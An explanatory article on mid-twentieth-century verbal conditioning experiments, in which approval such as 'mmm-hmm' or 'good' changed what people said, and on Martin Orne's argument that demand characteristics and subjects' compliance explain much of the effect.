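# Demand characteristics and compliance as an explanation of speech shaped by approval in experiments

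## The experiments in which approval changed what people said

Verbal conditioning means getting people to use some kind of word or statement more often by following it with a signal of approval, such as "good" or a murmured "mmm-hmm". Psychologists in the United States began to study it in earnest in the mid-1950s, mostly with university students and psychiatric patients. They typically reported that a listener could shift what people said with little more than that murmur, without the speakers knowing. The finding mattered outside the laboratory because therapists, interviewers and pollsters all make small noises of encouragement while people talk. Martin Orne, Monte Page and other sceptical psychologists argued that the subjects worked out what the experimenter wanted to hear and supplied it. Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues in an experiment from which a subject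 can infer what the experimenter hopes to find.

The method came from work with animals. The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner had studied how a rat that gets food for pressing a bar comes to press it more often. He called this operant conditioning, in which the consequence of an unprompted action changes how often the animal repeats it. Joel Greenspoon was a graduate student at Indiana University while Skinner chaired its psychology department. According to behavioranalysishistory's *Greenspoon, Joel*, an entry in an online history of the field, Greenspoon wanted to apply the same principles to people and to challenge the "non-directive" therapy that Carl Rogers had made popular, in which the therapist tries not to steer the client. Greenspoon argued that the therapist's "um-hmm" and "uh-huh" still reinforced the client's behaviour.

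Greenspoon was not the first to reward speech. Edward Thorndike had shown by 1935 that verbal rewards and punishments could modify it. But Kennedy (1967) explains in *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions* that researchers after Thorndike mostly treated talk as a way of expressing feelings, ideas and attitudes. Greenspoon treated it as behaviour in its own right, which an experimenter could count like presses of a bar.

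### Reinforcement, contingency and awareness

Reinforcement is a consequence, pleasant or not, that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Kennedy quotes Skinner as saying that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". An experimenter therefore has to find out by trial whether praise is a reinforcer for these people and this kind of word, and the results can be odd. *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (Maxwell, 1970) describes a study in which "good" worked and so did cigarettes or candy, but poker chips exchangeable for cigarettes or candy produced no significant change.

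The consequence must also be contingent, meaning that it depends on what the subject does. Approval is contingent if the experimenter says "good" after every plural noun and at no other time, but not if the experimenter says it every thirty seconds regardless of what the subject is saying.

Contingency awareness is the subject's knowledge of that connection. Researchers could not observe this knowledge directly, so they relied on what subjects could tell them. Tohge (1970), in *Discrimination and Contiguity Procedures in Verbal Conditioning*, used a common working definition, in which a subject is aware if he or she can state the contingency when an interviewer asks about it afterwards. This definition leaves a good deal open, since a subject may notice the murmur without knowing what causes it, or know exactly what causes it without supposing that the experimenter is hoping for more.

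### One session from start to finish

Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970), in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, tested 80 University of Cincinnati undergraduates individually, using the usual procedure. The experimenter asked each student to make up a sentence for each of 100 different past-tense verbs, shown on separate index cards.

For the first 20 cards the experimenter gave no approval. This period measured the base rate, or operant level, which is how often the subject produced the chosen response, a sentence containing "I" or "we", without encouragement. People differ in how readily they talk about themselves, so a raw count from later in the session would mean little without this measurement.

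From card 21 to card 70, the experimenter said "Good" immediately after each sentence containing "I" or "we" and said nothing after the others. If the subject produced more "I" and "we" sentences as the cards went by, this was conditioning in the descriptive sense, meaning a rise in the approved response.

For the last 30 cards the experimenter stopped giving approval and again kept quiet, and the rate of "I" and "we" sentences fell. Psychologists call this extinction, as they do when a rat presses a bar less often after the food stops. The fall matters because a rise alone might have another cause, such as a subject running short of ideas and drifting into sentences about herself.

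Finally the subject went to another room, where a different person asked what she had noticed. Many experimenters also used a control group that did the same task but never heard approval. Meyer and Crum (1966) used both checks in *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement*. Nobody received approval in the first five minutes, and one of the three groups received none in the remaining fifteen minutes either.

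### Greenspoon's plural nouns

*The Reinforcing Effect of Two Spoken Sounds on the Frequency of Two Responses* (Greenspoon, 1955) reports the experiment that made the field well known. Greenspoon recruited 75 students from elementary psychology and speech classes and asked them only to say words, in no particular order. Each session lasted fifty minutes. The experimenter said "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun with some subjects and "huh-uh" with others. Other groups heard one of the two sounds after every word that was not a plural noun, and a control group heard neither.

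"Mmm-hmm" raised the number of plural nouns above the control group's, and "huh-uh" lowered it. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, an encyclopedia entry, says that "mmm-hmm" more than doubled the number. Both sounds, however, raised the frequency of all other words. According to Maxwell, Greenspoon concluded that whether a sound reinforces depends partly on the response it follows. By the strict definition, "huh-uh" was a reinforcer for the other words and the opposite for plural nouns, although any English speaker would hear it as mild disapproval in both cases.

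After the extinction period, Greenspoon asked each student four questions. Ten of the 75 could state the connection between their words and the experimenter's sounds, and Greenspoon removed their data before the statistical analysis. Dixon (1966), in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, traces this rule to Skinner's view that a reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the person whose behaviour it reinforces. Removing the ten let Greenspoon say that the effect did not come from people who had noticed the connection, but that claim depended on the interview. Students who partly understood the connection, or who understood it but did not mention it, stayed in the analysis as unaware. When Leonard Krasner reviewed 31 studies of verbal conditioning in 1958, more than half reported no aware subjects, each by its own experimenter's definition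 of awareness.

The result drew attention. Kurt Salzinger, who later repeated the experiment, recalls in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (2008) that a colleague asked him about the "Greenspoon effect" as though it were entirely new. William Verplanck, one of the psychologists who tried to reproduce the result, found it easy to do so in experiments at Harvard University. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, Wilson and Verplanck (1956) had psychology students test fellow students, usually where the subject lived. Each subject was to say 800 words: 100 without approval, 300 with approval for one class of word, another 100 without approval, and 300 with approval for a different class. Some experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good", and the rest made a show of writing the word down.

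The rate of plural nouns rose in 13 of 14 subjects. The median rise was 95 per cent, but individual rises ranged from 6 per cent to 2,800 per cent. This spread suggests that the subjects were not all responding in the same way. Writing a word down worked about as well as murmuring. Adverbs were harder to test because nine of 16 subjects had a base rate of zero. They said no adverbs before approval began, so the experimenter had nothing to approve of.

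Wilson and Verplanck did not exclude aware subjects. Twelve of 14 subjects mentioned the murmurs or the writing. Of those twelve, six named the right class of word, two named something close to it, and four could not say what the approval was for. In a follow-up with words about travel or living things, 14 of 16 subjects said more of the approved words, yet only three of the 15 who answered questions both reported the signal and correctly identified the class. Wilson and Verplanck saw no striking difference in behaviour between the subjects who had noticed and those who had not.

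George Mandler and William Kaplan used nearly the same instructions as Greenspoon and the same "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns, but the sound had little effect on their subjects as a whole. They then asked the subjects what they had taken it to mean. Some had taken it as encouragement that they were saying the right kind of word, and others as a hint that they were going wrong. Maxwell reports that plural nouns had increased in the first group and decreased in the second. None of these subjects could state exactly what prompted the sound, so the meaning they gave it seems to have guided their speech without their knowing the rule.

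### Taffel's pronouns

Charles Taffel published the index-card task used in the Cincinnati session in the same year as Greenspoon's experiment. He wanted to know how conditioning might help in psychotherapy, and whether anxious people are easier to condition, as earlier research had found with eyelid responses. His subjects were 90 psychotic and neurotic hospital patients.

Each card carried a verb and six pronouns: "I", "we", "you", "he", "she" and "they". Each patient made 80 sentences, using the verb on the card and beginning with one of the pronouns. For one group, the experimenter said "good" after each sentence that began with "I" or "we". A second group saw a light bulb flash after the same sentences, and a third group received no signal. "Good" raised the rate of "I" and "we" sentences, but the light did not. How much the patients conditioned was related to their scores on an anxiety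 questionnaire. Taffel interviewed the patients briefly afterwards and judged that none of the 90 knew the purpose of the experiment or the connection between the pronouns and the signal.

Taffel's procedure became at least as popular as Greenspoon's, and it is much easier to run and score. Greenspoon's subjects, told simply to say words, could say anything, and the experimenter had to recognise plural nouns as they came. A subject with a Taffel card chooses from six pronouns, and would choose "I" or "we" a third of the time by chance. But having so few options also makes it easier for the subject to work out which ones earn a "good". Dixon adds that the pause between cards gives the subject time to think it over. Salzinger, who worked on verbal conditioning from the behaviourist side, blames the obviousness of these pronoun tasks for much of the later controversy, and holds that studies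 of continuous speech gave better evidence. It is therefore surprising that Taffel reported no aware patients at all, and his report became one reason for psychologists to argue over how to interview subjects.

### The same curve from different causes

In the successful experiments, the approved response starts at the subject's normal rate, rises while approval follows it, and usually drops when approval stops. Quite different processes could produce this pattern.

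When an experimenter says "good" after sentences that start with "I" or "we", a subject may produce more of them for any of three reasons. The word may strengthen the habit in the way that food strengthens bar-pressing. The subject may treat the cards as a puzzle and conclude that "I" and "we" are the right answers, until the experimenter's silence suggests that the rule no longer holds. Or she may gather that he likes those sentences and be happy to provide them for as long as he seems to care. In each case the rate rises with "good" and declines once it stops. The definition of reinforcement does not help to choose between these accounts, since it requires only that the behaviour become more frequent. Some of Wilson and Verplanck's subjects sounded very much like people being agreeable, with comments such as "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them". Others in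 the same experiments changed their speech but could report nothing.

Before the Cincinnati session began, half the students met a stranger outside the room who claimed to have just finished the experiment but actually worked for the experimenters. The stranger told them that the man inside seemed to want sentences with "I" or "We". From the first cards, before anyone had said "Good", these students used the two pronouns in about one and a half more sentences out of every ten than the other students did. After correcting for that head start, Richman and colleagues found no difference between the groups, either in how much pronoun use rose during approval or in how much it fell afterward.

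Richman and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the curves reflect what subjects choose to do. The data do not establish that, because the uninformed students could have produced the same curve for another reason. It is safer to conclude that the curve looks the same whether or not subjects knew beforehand what the experimenter wanted. The interviews did not separate the groups either. The interviewer classed 65 per cent of the uninformed students and 72.5 per cent of the informed ones as aware, so 11 of the 40 students who had heard the answer in the corridor did not give it when questioned.

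Psychologists have defended three explanations of the curve. Krasner and Verplanck held that approval can directly strengthen a way of speaking, whether or not the speaker notices. Don Dulany and Charles Spielberger held that the subject learns a rule about what earns approval and follows it. Orne and Page held that the subject guesses what the experimenter hopes to find and tries to provide it.

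## The case that approval strengthens speech without the speaker noticing

Orne and Page's explanation depends on subjects knowing there is an experiment and wondering what it is for. A student reciting words to a stranger in a laboratory fits this description well. The behaviourists' best evidence therefore comes from people who had little reason to wonder. Some were chatting with a friend, some were answering a telephone survey, and a few believed they were running the experiment themselves.

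### Opinions in ordinary conversation

In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955), 17 students, most of them Harvard undergraduates, tried to condition people who did not know they were in an experiment. The 24 subjects were mainly friends and roommates, along with a date, an uncle and a stranger. They talked in student rooms, restaurants and a hospital ward, and once over the telephone, about topics from Marxism to the pianist Liberace. If a subject seemed suspicious, the student dropped the experiment and kept talking.

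Each conversation had three ten-minute periods. In the first, the student did not react to the subject's opinions but counted them, disguising the tally as doodles or marks in the margin of a book. A statement counted as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think", "I believe" or "It seems to me". In the second period, the student responded to every opinion. Nine subjects heard agreement ("You're right", "That's so") or saw a nod and a smile, and eight heard their opinions paraphrased. In the third period, the student either disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding. The students contributed nothing else to the conversation except an occasional "What did you say?" when the subject began to run out of things to say.

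People might offer more opinions simply because a conversation has warmed up. To check for this, Verplanck had seven other subjects go through the periods in a different order, with agreement first, then silence, then agreement again. The table gives the median share of statements that were opinions.

| Subjects | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 subjects | No reaction: 32% | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Disagreement or silence: 33% |
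| 7 subjects | Agreement: 57% | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

All 24 subjects gave a larger share of opinions when the student approved of them than in the period before. If approval made no difference and each person's share were as likely to fall as to rise, all 24 would rise in about one experiment in 17 million. Twenty-one of the 24 gave a smaller share once approval stopped. The total number of statements per minute hardly changed, so people were not just talking more. The share of opinions rose by 85 per cent for the median subject, but by 5 per cent for one subject and more than elevenfold for another. The student had used paraphrase with both of those subjects.

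Verplanck reports that no subject showed any sign of knowing about the experiment or finding the conversation peculiar. Some became angry when the student began to disagree or lost interest, and seven left or fell silent before the last ten minutes were up. Verplanck adds that he once described the experiment to an acquaintance, who promptly tried it on him, and that he too gave more opinions without noticing.

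These subjects did not know they were in an experiment, so they cannot have been trying to help confirm its hypothesis. But compliance is broader than that. It means doing what another person wants because that person wants it, whether or not one privately agrees, and people comply with their friends all the time. A roommate may notice that his friend likes hearing his opinions and happily offer more. Verplanck does not describe anyone interviewing the subjects about what they made of all the agreement, so his evidence is only that they did not suspect an experiment, not that they failed to notice their friend's approval. He also counted only how often people framed a remark as an opinion, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds about Marxism or Liberace to please the listener.

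### What the student experimenters wrote down

A more serious weakness of the conversations was that the student who knew the expected result also decided what counted as an opinion, gave the approval and kept the tally. Only one of the 17 students used a tape recorder. Each student used their own standard for what counted as a statement, and the speaking rates that a student recorded for two different subjects tended to be similar (a rank correlation of 0.65), so the counts presumably depended partly on who was counting.

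The approval may also have affected how the students counted statements. When a student agreed with each opinion, his agreement marked where one statement ended and the next began, but when he kept silent he had to divide continuous talk into statements himself. Because the overall rate of statements stayed steady, this difference is less likely to have created the whole effect. Students may still have heard more opinions when they expected them.

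Verplanck rejected "without hesitation" the possibility that students had made up data, citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results. He also doubted that suggestion had altered what they heard, since some of them had been openly sceptical beforehand. He proposed that someone repeat the experiment and record both speakers on tape.

In 1961 Nathan Azrin and three colleagues, themselves behaviourists, published an attempt to repeat Verplanck's experiment. Their student experimenters again reported figures that seemed to support his finding. But when the team led students to expect that agreement would reduce the number of opinions, the students' figures tended to show a reduction. The team also learned that some students had departed from the procedure or invented data. When the researchers controlled the sessions more closely, they could not confirm Verplanck's finding.

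Azrin's team showed that a class of students could produce orderly results for the wrong reason, though it did not prove that Verplanck's students had cheated. This greatly weakens the one-in-17-million calculation, which excludes luck but not shared expectations that would push all the results in the same direction. The experiment that best protected subjects from guessing the hypothesis relied on experimenters who knew it and wanted a good mark.

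Verplanck already had reason for caution from a laboratory class he taught, described in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* (Verplanck, 1956). His students tried to reproduce Greenspoon's effect with plural nouns. A few succeeded with some subjects, but most failed with every subject. The successful students struck him as the best-looking, most mature and most socially acceptable in the class. He concluded that the method worked when the subject "cared" about what the experimenter did.

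This is hard to reconcile with Verplanck's report with Wilson that the Greenspoon effect was easy to reproduce. It also does little to separate the rival explanations, since a behaviourist can say that approval from an attractive or admired person is a stronger reinforcer, while someone who favours compliance can say that people try harder to please such a person. Verplanck's impression of his students was casual, and he did not measure their prestige.

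### "Good" over the telephone

Unlike the conversations, the telephone interviews tied approval to which side of a question the person took. Donald Hildum and Roger Brown reported the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1956, in which they telephoned Harvard students to ask about the university's general education programme. With some students the interviewer approved of answers that favoured the programme, and with others of answers that opposed it. Saying "good" moved the answers in the approved direction, but "mm-hmm", the sound that had worked for Greenspoon, did not. The students knew that they were answering a survey, but they had no particular reason to think that the interviewer's remarks were being studied.

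Politeness could explain this result. An interviewer who says "good" each time someone criticises the programme shows fairly clearly what he wants to hear, and it is easy to go along with him on the telephone. To find out whether the students had changed their minds, someone else would need to ask them again without the interviewer present.

In 1965, Chester Insko had interviewers telephone University of Hawaii students about a proposal to hold another Aloha Week, a local festival, in the spring. The interviewers said "good" to some students for answers in favour and to others for answers against. About a week later, the students filled in a class questionnaire on local issues that included a question about the festival. Those who had heard "good" for favourable answers still viewed the proposal more favourably than those who had heard it for unfavourable ones.

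If students had merely been agreeing with the caller, the difference should have disappeared after the call ended. Compliance could explain the later answers only if many students connected the questionnaire with the call and still wanted to please the caller. They may also have stuck to what they had said earlier to be consistent, in which case the effect would have lasted without much conviction. The festival was also a minor issue, and most people could change their view of it without giving up anything they cared about.

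Insko and Robert Cialdini later proposed that an interviewer who says "good" both reveals his own view and builds rapport, which gives the other person a reason to move towards that view. Someone who hears "good" after each criticism of the festival learns that the interviewer is against it and comes to like him. She then finds that she disagrees with a person she likes, and she can end the disagreement by changing her own attitude.

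Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes*, tested the first part of this explanation with 90 women at Ohio State University. Each woman met a friendly man who posed as another student but worked for the experimenters. A rigged draw made him the interviewer, and she then read a questionnaire he had supposedly filled in. The experimenters had invented his answers to match hers on eight of ten self-descriptions and six of seven attitudes, because people tend to like others who resemble them. A third of the women also read that he strongly favoured pay television, a third that he strongly opposed it, and a third read nothing about his view.

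The interviewer sat behind a partition, so that each woman could not see him nod or smile, and read out twelve statements about pay television, half favourable and half unfavourable. With some women he said "good" whenever the answer supported pay television, which meant agreeing with a favourable statement or disagreeing with an unfavourable one. With the others he approved of the opposite answers. Because the statements were mixed, a woman could not get approval just by saying "agree" more often, and had to take a side on pay television.

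Afterwards the women estimated the interviewer's attitude. They judged him more favourable to pay television if he had approved of favourable answers, and more opposed to it if he had approved of unfavourable ones. This held in all three groups, including the women who had read his supposed opinion a few minutes earlier. Ostrom and Goldstein found that people treat "good" as evidence of what the speaker believes, even when they have a more direct statement of it.

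Insko and Cialdini's account is closer to persuasion than to ordinary reinforcement, because it depends on what the listener learns from "good" about the interviewer's opinions. Food can strengthen a rat's bar-pressing without the rat learning anything about the experimenter's opinions. The listener may still be sincere, since people often sincerely adopt the views of those they like. But a person also needs to know what the interviewer thinks in order to comply with him. Ostrom and Goldstein's result would be expected from either sincere change or compliance, so the argument for a sincere change of attitude rests mostly on Insko's questionnaire.

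### Whether a report of awareness explains anything

Verplanck's *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962) gave a further behaviourist reply to critics who said that conditioning happened only in people who had noticed what was going on. Verplanck argued that psychologists should judge whether conditioning has occurred by the change in behaviour, not by the subject's account. That account is also behaviour, with its own causes, which may include approval. A psychologist who explains the rise in plural nouns by the subject's awareness still has to explain where the awareness came from and how it controls speech. Verplanck thought that most of his colleagues had done neither, and he called "awareness" a label for "an explanatory dead end".

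He and Stuart Oskamp tried to show that what people say they are doing can differ from what they do. They gave college students 110 picture cards to sort into two piles. The correct rule was that cards with one main object went to the right and cards with several went to the left. One group simply placed the cards. Before placing each card, the other two groups also had to state the rule they were trying. In one of these groups, the experimenter said "Right" or "Wrong" according to where the card went. In the other, he responded only to the stated rule. Once a student had been right ten times in a row, the experimenter began to say "Wrong" after four in every ten correct responses as well as after every incorrect one.

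The students rewarded for stating the rule stated a correct version on 94.2 per cent of the later trials but put the card in the correct pile on only 76.8 per cent. The students rewarded for placing the card correctly stated a correct version on 48.4 per cent of trials and placed the card correctly on 71.8 per cent. Verplanck concluded that the experimenter could strengthen the rule and the action separately, and that a subject "does not carry out his intentions".

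The second pair of figures supports him less than he thought. There were only two piles, so a student who followed a wrong rule would still place about half the cards correctly. A student who stated and followed a correct rule on 48.4 per cent of trials, and was right by chance on half of the others, would place about 74 per cent correctly. The students scored slightly lower than that, so their score can be explained without an unnoticed process.

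Chance cannot explain the gap between the first pair of figures, but deliberate reasoning could have produced it. These students quite often stated the correct rule and then put the card in the other pile. The experimenter was telling them "Wrong" on 40 per cent of the trials when they stated the rule correctly, and he did so after they had placed the card. A student might reasonably suspect that the placement was at fault and try the other pile next time.

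Another of Verplanck's experiments casts more doubt on the interviews that both sides relied on. Students tried to work out which pictures were "plusses" and which were "minuses", and a helper told each of them "Right" or "Wrong" after every answer. The helpers ignored the answers and followed a fixed schedule, saying "Wrong" on trials 1, 3, 4 and 7 and "Right" on all the others up to trial 30. There was no rule to find, but by the end of 70 cards all 25 students reported a rule they had been certain of.

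A confident statement of a rule, then, is poor evidence that following the rule earned the approval. Verplanck also found that when he questioned people at the end of his sorting experiments, their answers usually matched their behaviour poorly and seemed to reflect mainly the last few trials. If so, interviewers will have classed as aware some people who had made up an explanation on the spot, and as unaware some who had known the rule earlier but forgotten it. The same experiment is good evidence for Verplanck's opponents, because it shows how readily students in a laboratory look for a rule even when there is none.

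In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, Wilson and Verplanck noted that subjects seemed able to report the approved kind of word only if they had begun to say more of it. Perhaps people notice the change in their speech after it has begun. Page (1969), one of the strongest critics of attitude conditioning, accepted that this was possible in principle. Earlier studies had found that the subjects who showed the effect were largely those who reported awareness afterwards. Page pointed out that this correlation alone cannot show whether the awareness produced the effect or the effect produced the awareness.

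Behaviourists could also point to subjects who became aware late or not at all. Verplanck found such subjects in his experiments on movements. His students told each subject to work for points, and tapped a pencil on the table to award one. They did not say which movement earned points, such as touching the chin. About half of the subjects were making the movement at a steady rate long before they could say what earned the points. Verplanck's overall impression was that becoming aware seldom changed the behaviour.

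The experimenter had told these people to collect points, so they were certainly trying to do what he asked. But many could not have tapped their chins in order to earn points, because they did not know that chin-taps earned them. Some had partial ideas, such as "I think it has something to do with my chin", and a partial idea can be enough to earn points. Verplanck also reports that subjects who were told the rules in advance did at once what others did only after long training, and that they almost stopped responding as soon as he said there would be no more points. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* therefore contains evidence that knowledge can control this behaviour very effectively, whatever happens in people who lack it.

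### The subject who thought he was the experimenter

Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer published a cleverer approach in 1969. They suspected that verbal conditioning experiments had themselves been making subjects aware. An experimenter who gives someone a pointless task and occasionally says "good" practically invites that person to solve a puzzle. Rosenfeld and Baer gave the subject a different puzzle to think about, rather than trying to hide the experiment. They called this the "double-agent" procedure.

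Rosenfeld and Baer told their subject that he was the experimenter. His job was to interview another person and use reinforcement to make that person perform a particular movement more often. He used various verbal prompts to keep the interviewee talking, and the study was actually about two of these prompts.

The interviewee was in fact the experimenter. He made the movement after the interviewer used one of the two prompts and held it back after the other. To the interviewer, each movement looked like a success in conditioning someone else, but it also rewarded the interviewer for using the chosen prompt. Once the interviewer was using that prompt more often, the interviewee switched to rewarding the other one.

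The interviewee switched which of the two prompts to reward seven times, and each time the interviewer's preference switched too. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the interviewer frequently. He did not know that his speech was changing, and he had irrelevant theories about why he sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

This result is harder to explain as compliance than anything in Verplanck's conversations or the telephone interviews. To comply, a person needs some idea of what the other person wants. The interviewer believed that he was the one with a hidden purpose, and had no reason to think the interviewee cared which prompt he used. He did want to please the experimenters, but they had asked him to change the interviewee's movements and had not mentioned his own words. If he had worked out which prompt produced the movement, he would have had good reason to say so, because that would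 have solved the task he thought he was doing.

An explanation based on rules is slightly more plausible. One of the interviewer's irrelevant theories might have led him to change his manner, and in doing so he might have started using the rewarded prompt by accident. This could easily happen once, but it is much less likely to happen seven times, matching the timing of switches that someone else chose.

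The obvious limitation is the small number of people. The seven reversals came from a single interviewer, and Rosenfeld and Baer acknowledged that they had not been equally successful with everyone they tried. In a 1970 paper, they replaced the live interviewee with a "robot" that used recorded speech, to prevent a human accomplice from influencing the subject unintentionally, but this added only a few more people. Smith (1973) used a related procedure with 60 psychology students, in which the person who appeared to be running the session was again not the real experimenter. Smith wanted to know whether attitude changes produced this way would last, and describes earlier work as having changed attitudes as well as verbal learning. The reward in Smith's procedure coincided with the subject's response but did not depend on it, so the study does not directly repeat Rosenfeld and Baer's experiment.

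Seven reversals in one person are good evidence that approval, or something that works like it, can shape speech without the speaker noticing, but almost no evidence of how often this happens. Greenspoon's students and Taffel's patients were in a situation much more likely to make them think about the experimenter. Insko's results came from many more people and are nearly as hard to explain by compliance alone, because the students gave their later answers on a questionnaire, where no one responded with "good". But Insko came to explain those results by what the students had learned about the interviewer and how much they liked him, which is very different from conditioning a rat to press a bar.

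## Subjects who work out what is wanted and supply it

Verplanck's roommates did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have wondered about its purpose, but Greenspoon's students had agreed to take part in one. They spent fifty minutes saying words to a stranger who occasionally murmured. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, thought that agreeing to take part in an experiment changes how people behave from then on. Orne (1962) argued this about experiments with human subjects in general in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*.

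Orne reasoned that people who agree to take part in an experiment will do almost anything the experimenter asks, because they value science and want their session to be useful. This gives them a reason to work out what the experiment is meant to show, and once they have an idea, they behave in a way that confirms it. He called someone who does this a "good subject".

### What people will do for an experiment

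An experimenter asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and, once they had agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They were amazed and typically asked "Why?" When he made the same request of a similar group who had agreed to take part in a short experiment, they typically asked "Where?" *Communication by the total experimental situation* (Orne, 1973) describes a student's version with fried grasshoppers. Many people refused when the student just asked them to eat some. Others agreed to help with a psychological experiment, and nearly all of them started eating when the student took out a stopwatch and asked how many they could eat in thirty seconds.

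The best-known demonstration began when Orne wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter has. He needed a task that waking subjects would refuse or soon give up. Thomas Menaker, who ran the sessions, gave each subject some 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked for the sum of every two neighbouring numbers, which came to 224 sums a sheet. He took away the subject's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually", and left. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. Subjects generally kept going for several hours and hardly slowed down.

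Orne and Menaker then tried to make the work pointless. After each sheet, the subject picked up a card from a pile. Every card had the same instruction, to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. Subjects still carried on for several hours with little sign of hostility. When the experimenter questioned them afterwards, they had always found some purpose in the task, such as a test of endurance. They also assumed that someone was checking their sums, and Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, admits that they were right.

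Orne called this work "highly informal", with three or four subjects in each group. It shows that some people will do tedious work for hours because an experimenter asks them to, but not how many would. Orne also had no comparison group doing the same sums for some other reason. In *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, Orne and Holland (1968) imagined a comparison in which an employer asks a secretary to type a perfect letter, tear it up and type it again. They predicted that the employer would need a new secretary after two or three rounds.

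A larger gap in the argument is that the people doing sums were following instructions, whereas nobody told Greenspoon's students to say plural nouns. Willingness to obey therefore cannot by itself explain why they said more of them. Orne also had to show that people try to supply what the experimenter wants but has not asked for.

### Guessing the purpose

Students volunteer for money, for course credit or out of curiosity, but Orne believed that most of them also hope the study will contribute to science, and he thought this hope leads them to supply what the experimenter wants. At the end they often ask "Did I ruin the experiment?", which Orne took to mean, among other things, "Did I behave as the hypothesis predicts?" Their reactions to discomfort also suggest this hope. Orne noted in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (1966) that subjects who calmly give several blood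 samples for the research become annoyed if the assistant clumsily misses the vein and has to try again.

These are only Orne's impressions of his own volunteers, and he later advised caution in applying them to students who take part because their psychology course requires it.

Subjects who want an experiment to succeed have to know what would count as success. Experimenters rarely tell them, and students expect to hear lies anyway. Orne therefore thought that subjects treat the session as a problem to solve, using whatever clues they have. These clues, the demand characteristics, come from campus gossip, the way the experimenter recruited volunteers, the experimenter's manner and the laboratory itself, but Orne came to think the procedure was their most important source. If subjects take a test, receive some treatment and then take the same test again, "even the dullest college student"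 can tell that the experimenter expects a change. A student making up sentences from cards is in much the same position when the experimenter sits silently through the first twenty and then begins to say "good".

Orne found an example in studies of physical performance, in which he and Frederick Evans tested people both awake and hypnotised. People who were hypnotised for the first test did much better in it than they did later when awake. The others, who began awake, did about as well from the start as the first group had under hypnosis, and improved little or not at all when hypnotised. Nobody had told the subjects what result to expect. Orne concluded that those who began under hypnosis had realised from the order of the tests that the experimenter wanted to compare the two states, and had held back "at some level" when awake.

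Subjects can also guess wrong. Orne describes an experiment by Turner and Solomon, who wanted people to learn to move a lever to avoid an electric shock. Some never learned. The experimenters had begun by emphasising how much shock a person could tolerate, and these subjects thought the session was a test of endurance. When the experimenters added that subjects could learn to avoid the shock, everyone learned quickly. Some of Mandler and Kaplan's subjects said fewer plural nouns after "mmm-hmm", and they may have made a similar mistake. If so, they were cooperating too, although they did the opposite of what the experimenters wanted.

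### Cooperation without pretence

Orne wrote that subjects' response to demand characteristics "is not merely conscious compliance". In his first study using the idea, published in 1959, the effect he was looking for appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Yet whether a subject had grasped the hypothesis was a better predictor of his behaviour than his own account of what he had done. By 1969 Orne believed that subjects seldom deceive the experimenter on purpose, and that the cues they perceive only dimly may affect them most.

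On this view, subjects can know what the experimenter expects (demand awareness) without realising that they are acting on it. A student could honestly tell an interviewer that she had said whatever words came to mind. Orne and the behaviourists both allow that people may not notice why their speech is changing, but they disagree about the cause. For Orne, the student must have had some idea, however vague, of what would make the experiment succeed.

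Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, find a tension in Orne's 1962 paper, which sometimes describes subjects as placing themselves under the experimenter's control and sometimes as active problem-solvers who may even trick him. They propose that people can meet an expectation by faking the response, by imagining it, or by actually coming to have the experience that the situation calls for, and only the first of these is insincere in the ordinary sense.

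The best evidence that more than faking is involved comes from a lie detection study that Orne published with Gustafson in 1965. The lie detector recorded the skin's electrical response, which people cannot easily alter at will. An earlier laboratory study had found that people became harder to detect after hearing that the machine had caught them. Police interrogators often begin by showing a suspect that the machine works, on the assumption that this makes lies easier to detect. Many of the students Gustafson and Orne interviewed believed that only habitual liars can fool the machine, so they presumably wanted it to catch them.

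Gustafson and Orne therefore told one group of students that the lie detector cannot detect psychopaths and habitual liars, and another group that only highly intelligent, stable and mature people can fool it. They asked both groups to try to fool it. Each student drew a numbered card and kept the number secret while a recording listed the possible numbers. The experimenter then told half of the students in each group, chosen at random, their correct number, as if the machine had detected it. He told the other half a wrong number, as if they had fooled the machine.

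The two groups responded alike on the first trial. On the second, students who had got the outcome they hoped for responded less strongly to their number and became harder to detect. This was true both of students who wanted the machine to catch them and were apparently caught, and of those who wanted to fool it and apparently succeeded. The students' beliefs about the experiment had changed a response that they could hardly have faked. But the information appealed to their wish to seem normal or clever and gave them no particular reason to help confirm a hypothesis, so the study supports Orne's claim about unconscious influence better than his claim about good subjects.

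Orne also thought that cues could be too obvious. Students want the experiment to work, but they also think they should report honestly, because a false report would mislead science. Orne suspected that a student who became fully conscious of what the experimenter expected might therefore "lean over backwards to be honest" and respond in the opposite direction. He cited indirect support from Robert Rosenthal, who had found that experimenters biased their results less, or even in reverse, when they were paid extra for good ones. The Cincinnati students who learned in the corridor what the experimenter wanted instead supplied more of it. They may have felt less need to resist because they were only making up sentences, so using "I" or "we" did not mean reporting anything false.

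### People who only imagine the treatment

The obvious way for Orne to find out what subjects were guessing was to ask them after the session. He called this the post-experimental inquiry, and thought most experimenters wasted it. Subjects realise that they are not supposed to know too much and that the experimenter may discard their data if they do. Greenspoon did discard the data of the ten students who could state the connection. The experimenter does not want to lose data either, so neither side asks or says much, an arrangement Orne called a "pact of ignorance".

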